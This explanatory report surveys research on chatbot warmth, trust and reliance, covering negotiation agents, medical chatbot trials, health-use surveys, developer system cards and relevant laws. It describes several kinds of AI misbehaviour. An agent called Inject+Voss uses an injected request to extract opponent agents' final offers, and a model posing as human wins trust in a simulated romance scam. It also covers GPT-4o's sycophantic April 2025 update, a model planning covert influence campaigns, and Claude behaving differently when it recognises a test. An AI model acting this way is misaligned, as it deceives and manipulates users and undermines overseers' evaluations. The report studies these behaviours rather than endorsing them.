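Warmth did not generally make people more trusting. In one scenario, an AI assistant helped someone make connections while concealing conflicting professional interests, and participants rated the agent as less truthful when it was warmer. In another, an AI representing a health organisation had a reason to play down travel restrictions. Instructing this agent to infer and respond to the user's beliefs moderately lowered its ratings for truthfulness. Participants may have sensed that the agent was trying to influence them, which would have been a good reason to trust it less.

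In the hiring negotiations, transparency had the strongest effects. Participants who could see some of the manager's reasoning rated the manager less truthful in both versions, perhaps because they could see that it was bargaining against them. Transparency lowered the points scored in the version where one side's gain was the other's loss, and raised them in the version that allowed trades.

These results are tentative. Each scenario had only 58 participants, split across at least five versions of the agent, so each group had about a dozen people or fewer. The analysis also estimates the size of effects without testing whether they could be due to chance.

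Cohen and colleagues also ran 2,000 simulations in which a language model played the user, and the results often differed from those with real people. In the simulated hiring negotiations, the user's personality mattered most, and agreeable candidates scored fewer points. With real people, the agent's characteristics mattered most and agreeableness had little effect. But only nine of the 116 people in the hiring negotiations scored low on agreeableness, so any effect of agreeableness would have been very hard to detect.

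In one scenario with a hidden motive, transparency made the agent less truthful in the simulations and more truthful with people, according to a model that graded the conversations. But the people rated the transparent agent as less truthful. A study with only simulated users and automatic grading would have missed their distrust.

People may also treat an opponent differently just because it is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players in groups of three proposed how to divide points. When human proposers faced one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI, they offered the first an average of 3.33 points and the second 2.39. AI proposers showed a similar gap, offering 3.23 and 2.58. The gap did not clearly shrink over ten rounds.

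A proposer who trusts an AI might still offer it less because it has no use for the points or seems likely to accept less. Whatever the reason for low offers, an agent that bargains for someone could start at a disadvantage if it discloses that it is an AI, which gives its owner a motive to hide that fact.

### Skill without evidence of understanding

Language models can now bargain well against trained people. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested them on scenarios from a business school's negotiation course, and GPT-5 matched or outperformed students who had spent a semester studying negotiation. An earlier paper, *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people with four models and found that people inferred their opponents' positions and adapted, while the models stuck to extreme offers whatever their bargaining power. More capable models did no better than weaker ones in that study,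 but GPT-5's results suggest that they now do.

Good results alone don't show that a model understands its opponent, just as models could win the economic games without inferring the other player's beliefs. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), groups of people and groups of language models gained similar amounts from trading. But the models made cautious proposals that the other models usually accepted, while people conceded less and were refused more often. Statistical agents built for the task gained the most, though they made aggressive proposals that often failed.

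The most successful all-round agent in the competition, NegoMate, came closest to using an explicit model of the other side. Its instructions were to analyse its opponent's likely priorities, and what each side knew, before making an offer. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for value created, value claimed and the opponent's satisfaction. But the analysis also covered its own goals, prices and strategy, so it is unclear how much the part about the opponent helped. NegoMate also didn't always keep track of the conversation. In one transcript, it accepted $100 just after the buyer had lowered the offer to $90.

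Some researchers have instead given agents estimates of how trustworthy the others are. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiated repeatedly in groups. In one set of results, they reached agreement 47% of the time without estimates and 53% with one type of estimate, but the margins of error were 7 and 12 percentage points. With another type, they reached agreement about 46% of the time. The estimates may not have helped much because an agent can know that a partner is honest without knowing which deal the partner would accept.

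None of these experiments compared two agents that differed only in whether they had an accurate account of the other side's priorities. The hiring task would suit such a comparison because its points show exactly how much value an agent misses by getting the candidate's priorities wrong.

### A friendly opponent

The competition's results are somewhat reassuring for someone bargaining against a warm agent, because warm agents gave money away on average. Agents gained more when their opponent was warmer, even counting only negotiations that ended in a deal. In negotiations over the table, facing an opponent 50 points warmer was worth about $6 more per deal.

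A company has no reason to deploy an agent like that. It would want one like Therapist 2.0, which is friendly and curious but firm about price. Mayer and colleagues' account of trust explains why such an agent could mislead people. Its manner suggests benevolence, though its job is to get the best terms for someone else. People who trust it for its manner can lose money in a negotiation, much as scam victims do, even if the agent says nothing false.

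How much the trusting side loses depends on what it reveals. Buyers rarely benefit from revealing the most they would pay. Suppose the chair's buyer is on course to pay $80, then tells a sympathetic seller that they would pay up to $120. If the seller now insists on $119, the buyer's gain falls from $40 to $1.

Priorities are different, because the two sides cannot find a good trade unless at least one of them reveals some of its own priorities or guesses some of the other's. In the hiring example, the candidate gains 700 points by offering an August start in exchange for a higher salary. If the candidate instead tells a friendly manager that the date doesn't really matter, the manager can choose August and leave the salary at $110,000. The candidate then loses 800 points, while the manager gains 2,400. A trusting candidate is more likely to mention the date without asking for anything in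 return.

No experiment described here measured whether warmth leads people to disclose such things to an AI opponent. The clearest case of disclosure in the competition had little to do with warmth. An agent called Inject+Voss asked its opponents to list their planned offers, including their best and final one, and told them it would not see the answer. In one negotiation over the chair, the buyer wrote that its final offer was $120. The seller accepted at once and took the whole $80.

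Inject+Voss ranked second for value claimed but in the bottom 4% for opponents' satisfaction. Walsh notes that people would probably see through a request like the one Inject+Voss made, whereas language models tend to follow instructions. When people reveal their limits, it is more likely because they feel understood, are tired or want the conversation to end. We can't learn how often that happens from agents bargaining with each other.

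People also differ from agents in what they stand to lose, since an agent that walks away from a job offer has no rent to pay. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when power is very unequal, because a side with poor alternatives may stay even if the other treats it coldly. A patient who needs an insurer to approve an operation is in roughly that position. Warmth might not affect whether the patient accepts the insurer's terms, but it could affect whether they appeal.

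Vaccaro and Curhan suggest running large numbers of negotiations between agents and using smaller samples of people to correct the results. This could save money if agents differ from people in consistent ways. But in Cohen and colleagues' experiment, some effects changed direction between simulated and real users, so researchers would need enough people in each kind of negotiation to detect such reversals.

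People could also send an agent to bargain for them, so that a friendly opponent has less chance to win them over. But they would have to trust the agent with the highest price they would pay, and the buyer agent that negotiated against Inject+Voss revealed that price when asked.

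## Trials and observed use in medicine, money and personal advice

Participants in the experiments on warmth and bargaining had little to lose by trusting a chatbot. Studies of patients, real money and chatbots already in public use involve higher stakes, but few vary the chatbot's warmth. Most of this evidence is about medicine, where a system's success depends heavily on how it obtains the facts of a case.

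### Diagnosis when every fact is available

AI systems can now outperform physicians on hard cases if the information they request is available. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose cases step by step. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

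In the test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), the system or physician decides which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to settle on a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case and releases facts on request.

Choosing good questions is a large part of giving good advice, and MAI-DxO evidently does it well. But patients often leave out symptoms they consider trivial or embarrassing and have mistaken theories about what is wrong, and the Gatekeeper doesn't reproduce either problem. The physicians also worked alone, without the specialists who might join them on such cases. The simulations couldn't show whether anyone's health would improve. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which real patients will talk to the system.

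### What patients leave out

A patient's first message may be very short and already contain a wrong guess. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four cases they had written, each with a short, vague opening message. Two of the messages include a guess. One patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning", but has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting could be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

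Each model handled each case once with no instructions and once with a short prompt to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, recommend the right level of care and summarise the case for a clinician.

| | No instructions | With the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
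| First reply to the vomiting patient asked about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Model corrected an unsafe plan once the patient had stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The models may have failed to notice what the vomiting patient did not know, though this is an interpretation, since Hua and colleagues did not test theory of mind. The patient knows about the diabetes and the missed injection but does not know that they matter, so leaves them out. A model that worked this out would ask about them. The models did much better with unsafe plans that patients stated outright, such as going to sleep and waiting for the illness to pass.

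A simpler explanation is that the models matched the words "food poisoning" to standard advice about food poisoning. They responded very differently to "chest hurt", opening with emergency warnings and questions even without the prompt. A model could also ask about diabetes by following a checklist, without inferring what the patient believes. The prompt's list of things to ask about included age, severity, timing and danger signs but not existing illnesses, at least in the published summary, and two of the three models still didn't ask about those illnesses.

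The test was tiny, and the researchers chose the cases to demonstrate the problem. Early advice isn't always harmful either, since small sips of water suit most people who are vomiting. But the order can still matter. When the researchers sent the food-poisoning message to ChatGPT itself, it asked about major medical conditions only at the end of a long reply about fluids, bland food and warning signs, so someone too ill to read that far would miss the question.

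Larger tests of whether chatbots send people to the right level of care have produced worrying but disputed results. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, assessed written cases. It recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that patients could have managed at home. A response to that study, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), argues that failure rates depend partly on how researchers present the cases. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often the tool misdirects real patients.

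### A chatbot in a primary care clinic

Trials with real patients avoid some of these doubts. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a clinic in Boston. One hundred adults with urgent but not emergency appointments chatted with it up to five days before seeing a clinician, who received the transcript and a summary.

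AMIE is designed to address missing facts. During the conversation, it tracks possible diagnoses and the information it still lacks, and uses both to choose its next question. Before giving its assessment, it tells the patient what it has understood and invites corrections. This step gives patients a chance to notice a misunderstanding and does not require a general theory of mind.

Eight weeks later, the researchers checked the records of the 98 patients who had also kept their appointments. AMIE had listed the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, among its first seven suggestions in 90% of cases and first in 56%. About half of these final diagnoses were based on a clinician's judgement, with no test to confirm them. Physicians who didn't know the source of each plan rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe as the clinicians' own, but less practical and less cost-effective.

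A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons. That is reassuring, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out an uncommon danger. If 3% of conversations needed stopping, the chance of seeing none in 100 would still be about 5%:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat and stayed at the higher level after the appointment. In interviews, 20 of the patients often called AMIE empathetic and said that its careful questions and plain language made them feel understood. Many had been sceptical at first. This is some of the best evidence that real patients can feel understood by a chatbot, and it fits the idea that feeling understood leads to trust.

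All the patients used the same version of AMIE, so the study does not establish that its manner improved their opinions of AI. A blunter version that asked the same questions might have impressed them just as much. The questionnaire also measured opinions of AI in general, including its usefulness and dangers, rather than willingness to depend on AMIE. Before patients filled it in, the supervising physician had spoken to them, addressed their concerns and corrected any errors, so some of the improvement may have come from knowing that a doctor was checking.

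The trial also excluded patients with mental health complaints or known pregnancies, who are among those for whom an adviser's understanding matters most. Two people had to leave the study after starting the chat because one wanted to discuss a pregnancy-related matter and the other a mental health problem, which were not the reasons recorded for their appointments.

### Trust in wrong answers

Without a doctor to check the answers, patients may not notice when a chatbot is wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), participants could not reliably tell AI answers to medical questions from doctors' answers. They rated even inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as doctors' answers. The difference in trustworthiness was not statistically significant, although one of the paper's headings describes the inaccurate AI answers as "more trustworthy".

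The answers came from an older model, and today's chatbots probably make fewer such mistakes. But the participants had difficulty mainly because they lacked the knowledge to recognise an error, and a better chatbot doesn't supply that knowledge. The experiment with false claims about ginger and cancer suggests that style can make errors even harder to recognise.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested whether people learn from experience which chatbots to trust. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts alone, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant and could change their answers. For the first four, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth was used to measure how much influence the assistant had gained or lost.

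When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, assistants that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and those that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers didn't assign assistants to flatter, so it may not have been the cause.

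In a further experiment with feedback, people relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, so the result provides little evidence about how a chatbot would compare with a doctor.

These were puzzles, and the participants in the first experiment were undergraduates with nothing at risk. The result still matters for medicine, where feedback is often slow or misleading. Someone who takes an antibiotic for flu on a chatbot's advice will usually get better within a week or two anyway, and may conclude that the chatbot was right. Similarly, a tenant who asks a chatbot about a lease clause may learn whether the answer was correct only if a dispute arises years later.

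### Real donations and personal advice

There is less evidence on decisions about money, and the best of it concerns donations rather than investing or borrowing. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after discussing it with an AI chatbot or another person, or without advice. They rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but also more sycophantic. The AI advisers shared more facts and more often explained their recommendations.

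Yet donations did not differ between the groups, so higher trust ratings did not lead to greater influence. Similarly, people in other experiments trusted one adviser more but did not follow its advice more. Participants also found the AI advisers both more sycophantic and more trustworthy, which suggests that noticing flattery doesn't always protect people from it.

Donations are a special case because people may already know how much they want to give, and no amount is objectively right. Someone choosing a pension has less information to guide them and may depend more on the adviser. Maier and colleagues could not score the advice about donations, but researchers could score pension advice by checking whether the pension's fees and risks suited the person.

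People seem to act on AI advice about their own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. This behaviour was self-reported, and some people may already have been planning to do what the chatbot recommended.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a rare month-long trial that varied a trait close to warmth, comparing AI that sought a relationship with the user to AI that avoided one. The relationship-seeking AI made people feel slightly more positive in the moment, by about 2.5 percentage points, but this benefit faded with repeated use. Over the month, it had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

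People assigned to discuss emotional issues ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to discuss politics (0.06 standard deviations), though a single conversation had no such effect. A study lasting one afternoon would have found the pleasant feelings but missed their fading and the small decline in emotional health. These results concern wellbeing and don't show whether a month of warmth makes people more willing to follow bad advice, a question that short experiments on trust also leave open.

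### A simulated romance scam

Someone who wants to exploit trust has reason to make a chatbot seem warm. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied romance baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend or court people online, then persuade them to put money into fake investments. For seven days, each volunteer texted both a university staff member and a language model that claimed to be human. Both tried to build trust through friendly, supportive conversation, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

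Of the 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. They trusted the model more than the human overall (p = 0.007) and felt more connected to it. The largest difference was in emotional trust, while the difference in perceived reliability could have been due to chance (p = 0.076). The volunteers also followed more of the model's requests, and 46% installed its app, compared with 18% for the human's.

These percentages correspond to about ten people who installed the model's app and four who installed the human's. If everyone who installed the human's app also installed the model's, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If one person installed only the human's app, it would arise about 7% of the time. The human also recommended a puzzle game while the model recommended a productivity tool, and some volunteers may have preferred the tool.

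Volunteers described the model as caring and a good listener, and one said that it "made me feel heard and understood". They sent it 70 to 80% of their messages. The trust may have come from the model's warmth or from its persistence, since the researchers designed it to check in after long silences if the volunteer seemed open to talking. The experiment did not vary warmth and persistence separately.

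The human partners whom Prada (2026) calls scammers in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* were staff with six hours of training, and professional criminals would probably have done better. Nobody lost money, so the 46% does not estimate how many people would fall for a real scam. Most importantly, the volunteers believed that both partners were human. The result shows that a model can win trust while hiding what it is, but people may be warier of an adviser they know to be a machine.

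### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest documented case of a company unintentionally making a chatbot more agreeable is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

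The update combined several changes, including new uses of memory, more recent data and a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Because the changes went out together, no one can tell from the incident alone how much each one contributed.

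Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But its standard test results looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. OpenAI released the model largely because of their response, and later said this was "the wrong call".

Incidents usually lack a comparison group, so it is hard to know what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI had one here because it ran an A/B test with a small group of users, comparing the new version with the existing one. The test recorded ratings, preferences and how much people used the model, but not whether the advice was right or what people did with it.

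The episode therefore confirms outside the laboratory that users can, at least briefly, like a model that serves them badly. It is weaker evidence of harm, because in its account OpenAI didn't estimate how many people acted on bad advice during those few days, or compare their decisions with those of people who had used the earlier version. The company did say that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

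### How many people use chatbots for health

Surveys suggest that between a fifth and a third of American adults now use chatbots for health information, depending partly on the question.

| Survey | Dates | What it counted | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | October 2025 | Get health information from chatbots at least sometimes | 22% |
| West Health-Gallup | October–December 2025 | Use AI for physical or mental health information | 25% |
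| KFF | February–March 2026 | Turn to AI for health information or advice | 32% |
| Pew | June 2026 | Ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

The first figure comes from Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*, the second from HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) and the third from SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust*. The last comes from Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026), which reports on a survey of 3,488 people. Use has probably grown, but the questions differ too much for the table to show the size of the increase.

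In Kikuchi and colleagues' survey, 25% of adults had used a chatbot to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% had used one to help decide whether to see a doctor. The second group makes up about 44% of those who use chatbots for health. If a chatbot misses a serious illness, people in this group could decide not to see a doctor who might have found it.

*CARE-Bench* cites an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which nearly one in five involved assessing personal symptoms or discussing a condition. Conversation records don't rely on people's memory, but they end when the conversation does, so they can't show whether someone later went to a doctor.

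Most users seem satisfied. In the June survey, 47% of those who used chatbots for health found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% found it somewhat helpful and 5% found it unhelpful. But someone with flu who asked for an antibiotic and got the name of one might also call the reply very helpful, even though antibiotics don't treat flu. In earlier Pew research that Kikuchi and colleagues cite, people who used chatbots for health information were more likely to call it convenient than accurate.

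Willingness to share personal health information is closer to trust in the sense of being willing to be vulnerable, and users were more divided about it. About 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing this information, 42% were somewhat comfortable, and 26% were not very or not at all comfortable. This discomfort could make the advice worse, because patients who worry about privacy may leave out the fact most relevant to their question. The survey had no question about how warm or understanding people found their chatbot, so it can't show whether either quality affects what they share.

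Many people use chatbots in addition to seeing a doctor. In the West Health-Gallup survey, more than half said they used AI before or after seeing one. Use was also more common among upper-income adults (48%) than lower-income ones (28%) in the June survey, so lack of money is not the main reason. But among people who had used AI for health information in the past month, 27% told West Health-Gallup they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 14% said they could not. These users are less likely to have a doctor who will correct the chatbot's mistakes, as the supervising physicians did in the Boston trial.

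## What is tested before release and what is missing

OpenAI's pre-release tests of its April 2025 update to GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy. Developers now publish more about how their models treat users, mostly in the system cards (Google calls them model cards) that accompany new models and describe their tests and known faults.

### What developers measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports scores for sycophancy and warmth. Anthropic had other AI models probe each Claude model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, using about 2,100 largely handwritten scenarios. A judge model then scored the sessions on several dozen qualities. Sycophancy meant unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and warmth meant a positive attitude toward the user, including when Claude disagreed.

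Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models, but it was also less warm than Mythos 5 and more often a "wet blanket", Anthropic's term for a discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. In June, Anthropic had reported a similar change in Claude Sonnet 5, with much less sycophancy and slightly more wet-blanket replies. Developers change many things between models, so we can't conclude from two releases that reducing sycophancy made Claude colder. A test like FIGS, which scores yielding and coldness separately, could help developers check this before release.

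The audit scores don't show how often Claude would give bad advice, such as approving of an antibiotic for flu. The judge scored sycophancy even in sessions where it was unlikely to arise, so the average depends on the mix of scenarios. Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

Anthropic's results for conversations about suicide and self-harm are easier to interpret. A model played the user over several messages, and the table shows how often Claude responded appropriately throughout the conversation. The first row is for the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. The second is for Anthropic's own chatbot, which adds a system prompt.

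| | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| API, no system prompt | 58% (±14) | 63% (±10) | 69% (±9) | 60% (±14) |
| Anthropic's chatbot | 100% | 90% (±6) | 90% (±9) | 94% (±7) |

Without the system prompt, the new model sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, which implied that it was a valid way to cope. It also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help. These remarks came in replies that discouraged self-harm, but Anthropic still considered them undesirable. It changed its chatbot's system prompt before launch, which partly fixed the problem. A company that builds a counselling service on the API gets the behaviour seen without the system prompt unless it adds its own safeguards.

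In an earlier account of these tests, Anthropic reported scores of 86% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 56% for the older Opus 4.1. It attributed the improvement partly to models becoming better at acknowledging users' beliefs without reinforcing them. This skill is close to belief tracking, but the score also depends on many other things, such as whether the model suggests a helpline. Anthropic updates its tests between releases, so the 86% and the 60% are not comparable.

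OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model improved on a test of emotional reliance for users under 18. When OpenAI introduced an emotional reliance test for an update to GPT-5, it defined a failure as output that breaks its policies on unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. The test therefore measures the model's output and cannot show whether users become dependent on it.

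OpenAI also tests health advice against criteria written by physicians. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, good performance includes recognising when the model needs more context and explaining uncertainty without sounding too confident. A model might do well by asking what the flu patient has already taken, even if it hasn't worked out what the patient believes. None of the main headings in OpenAI's card mentions sycophancy, warmth, belief tracking or overreliance, though some of the health and mental health tests may touch on them.

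Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that the model did better than Gemini 3.0 Pro on "tone" in automated tests. Google lists this result alongside results for safety and unjustified refusals, so "tone" probably refers more to how the model declines requests than to its general friendliness.

All three companies have since published documents on newer models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists an October 2026 card for Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

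The September cards from Anthropic and OpenAI have no section on whether a model can work out what a user knows, or on how often people follow its wrong advice. Anthropic's audit does score "supporting user autonomy", but a judge model assigns that score from the conversation alone. The companies' stated aims go further than these tests. In its constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter users or try to increase their reliance on it. OpenAI does not want its models to encourage relationships that make users of any age dependent on them. To find out whether they meet these aims, the companies would need to measure what users do.

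### Simulated users and models that notice a test

Simulated users make it easy to test thousands of conversations, but they may not write as real users do. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) point out that most safety tests of mental health chatbots are small and simulated, and that nobody knows how closely the language in these tests matches real use. They analyzed 20,000 real conversations instead. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot, so they have a commercial interest in how people judge such products.

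Anthropic acknowledges similar limits to its audit. The scenarios may not unfold as real ones would, most are in English, and few are very long. In another test from the same card, a version of Mythos 5.1 planned covert influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. The same caution should apply to sycophancy scores, since a test with a simulated user can show that a model agreed with a false belief but not whether a person would have acted on it.

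Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic examined Claude's internal activity during its audits for signs that it was treating the situation as a test. A judge model linked such signs to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If Claude flatters people less when it suspects a test, its sycophancy scores will look better than they should.

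### What the law requires

Few of the rules on medical, therapeutic and companion chatbots deal with warmth or reliance. The table describes the main ones as enacted, and later amendments may have changed some details.

| Rule | What it covers | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, enforced by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease | For many devices, FDA review of safety and effectiveness, or of similarity to a device already on sale |
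| EU AI Act (2024) | Chatbots in general, with stricter rules for medical devices that need an outside assessment | Telling users that they are talking to an AI, from August 2026; risk management, testing and human oversight for the medical devices |
| Illinois Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Therapy | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, and they may not let an AI conduct it |
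| California SB 243 (in force since January 2026) | Companion chatbots | Telling users it is an AI if they might think it human; a protocol for suicidal users; break reminders for known minors every three hours |
| California AB 489 (in force since January 2026) | AI that gives health advice | No wording or design that implies a licensed health professional is giving the advice |

The FDA's authority depends on what a product is for. Anthropic states in its card that Claude is "not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition", wording that closely follows the legal definition of a device. A general chatbot sold on these terms usually needs no FDA review, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The FDA had not authorised any mental health devices based on generative AI when one of its advisory committees discussed them in November 2025.

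The EU AI Act is the only one of these laws that mentions overreliance. It requires makers of high-risk systems to help the people overseeing those systems stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. This requirement could protect a patient if a nurse checks the chatbot's advice, but it does not oblige the maker to measure how often patients follow bad advice. These duties were due to begin for medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

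The Illinois law comes closest to regulating theory of mind, because it forbids licensed professionals to let an AI detect emotions or mental states in therapy. The ban applies even when the AI is correct, so it prevents some harmful mistakes but also rules out some useful inferences, such as detecting a client's despair.

None of these laws specifically covers a change of tone after approval, though two have general provisions that could apply. The maker of an FDA-cleared device needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has already accepted a plan for that change. The EU Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose.

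A warmer tone that made a medical chatbot less accurate should qualify under either provision. But the maker is usually the first to decide whether a change matters, and may see friendlier wording as cosmetic if it has never tested how tone affects accuracy or reliance. Neither provision would have applied to the GPT-4o update, because ChatGPT was a general chatbot. The Illinois and California laws don't require approval, so a change of tone can't trigger a new approval.

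### Trust questionnaires and observed reliance

Developers could ask users how much they trust a chatbot, but the answers need careful interpretation. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, presents a recent questionnaire, the PT-LLM-8, in which users rate the language model they use most on truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, transparency, accountability and compliance with laws. The researchers tested it on 752 users in the United Kingdom with an average age of 29.

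The scale measures perceived trustworthiness, which is a judgement about the system's qualities. Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish this from willingness to rely on the system. The scale's eight qualities do not include warmth or benevolence, so it could miss much of what a friendly tone changes.

Answers to the eight questions were highly consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.90. If the items vary by similar amounts, alpha gives a rough estimate of the average correlation r between any two of the k items:

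r = α / (k − (k − 1)α) = 0.90 / (8 − 7 × 0.90) ≈ 0.53

The scale's high consistency means that people who thought their chatbot was truthful also tended to think it protected their privacy and obeyed the law. Few users can check whether a chatbot does either, so the ratings may partly reflect a general liking for the product. The scale therefore measures people's opinion precisely, but its consistency is not evidence that the opinion is correct.

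For this reason, a higher trust score alone is no evidence of safety. The score could rise because the chatbot has become more accurate, or because it has become more persuasive while making the same mistakes. A measure of whether people can tell good advice from bad avoids this problem:

discrimination = share of right advice followed − share of wrong advice followed

In the invented example of a plain and a warm chatbot that give identical advice, discrimination was 50 points with the plain version (90% − 40%) and 5 points with the warm one (95% − 90%). The warm version would probably have scored higher on a trust questionnaire.

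Stated trust also didn't match behaviour in the studies of ChatGPT's perceived consciousness and of donations. Questionnaires can't replace a record of which advice people followed, but they can help explain why, for example by showing whether people ignored sound advice because they worried about privacy.

### The missing trial

A trial could separate the effects of warmth and belief tracking by varying both at once. Half the participants would get a warm chatbot and half a plain one. Within each half, the chatbot would correctly identify the beliefs of some participants and misjudge those of the others. All four groups would receive a mixture of right and wrong advice.

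Suppose a participant believes that antibiotics cure flu. The four versions might begin like this:

| | Good belief tracking | Poor belief tracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warm | "I'm so sorry you're ill. You seem to expect an antibiotic to cure this." | "I'm so sorry you're ill. You seem to worry that antibiotics are dangerous." |
| Plain | "You seem to expect an antibiotic to cure this." | "You seem to worry that antibiotics are dangerous." |

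Each opening could be followed by the right advice (antibiotics don't work against flu) or the wrong advice (take an antibiotic for five days). The advice would be worded identically in all four versions. Otherwise the warm version might also sound more competent, as in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment, or contain more errors, as in Ibrahim and colleagues' trained models.

Because researchers can't give sick people false advice about their treatment, they could invent an illness, teach participants a few facts and one misconception about it, and pay them for choosing the right treatment. Everyone would start with a known false belief, and nobody could look up the answer. Before the main trial, other people should rate the openings to check that the warm ones seem warmer and that good tracking makes people feel better understood.

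The main outcomes would be overreliance and discrimination, with trust secondary. If warmth increased overreliance equally in both columns, developers should worry about tone however well the model understands its users. If warmth increased overreliance only when combined with good tracking, making a model better at reading its users would also make its errors more dangerous. Neither the studies of warmth and trust nor the trial at the Boston clinic can distinguish between these possibilities.

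### How many people the trial needs

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose people follow wrong advice from the plain chatbot 40% of the time, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50% with the warm one. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs n people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

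That makes 770 people in total, who could be divided among all four versions because the test of warmth combines the good and poor tracking groups. The same 770 would also be enough to test for an equally large effect of belief tracking.

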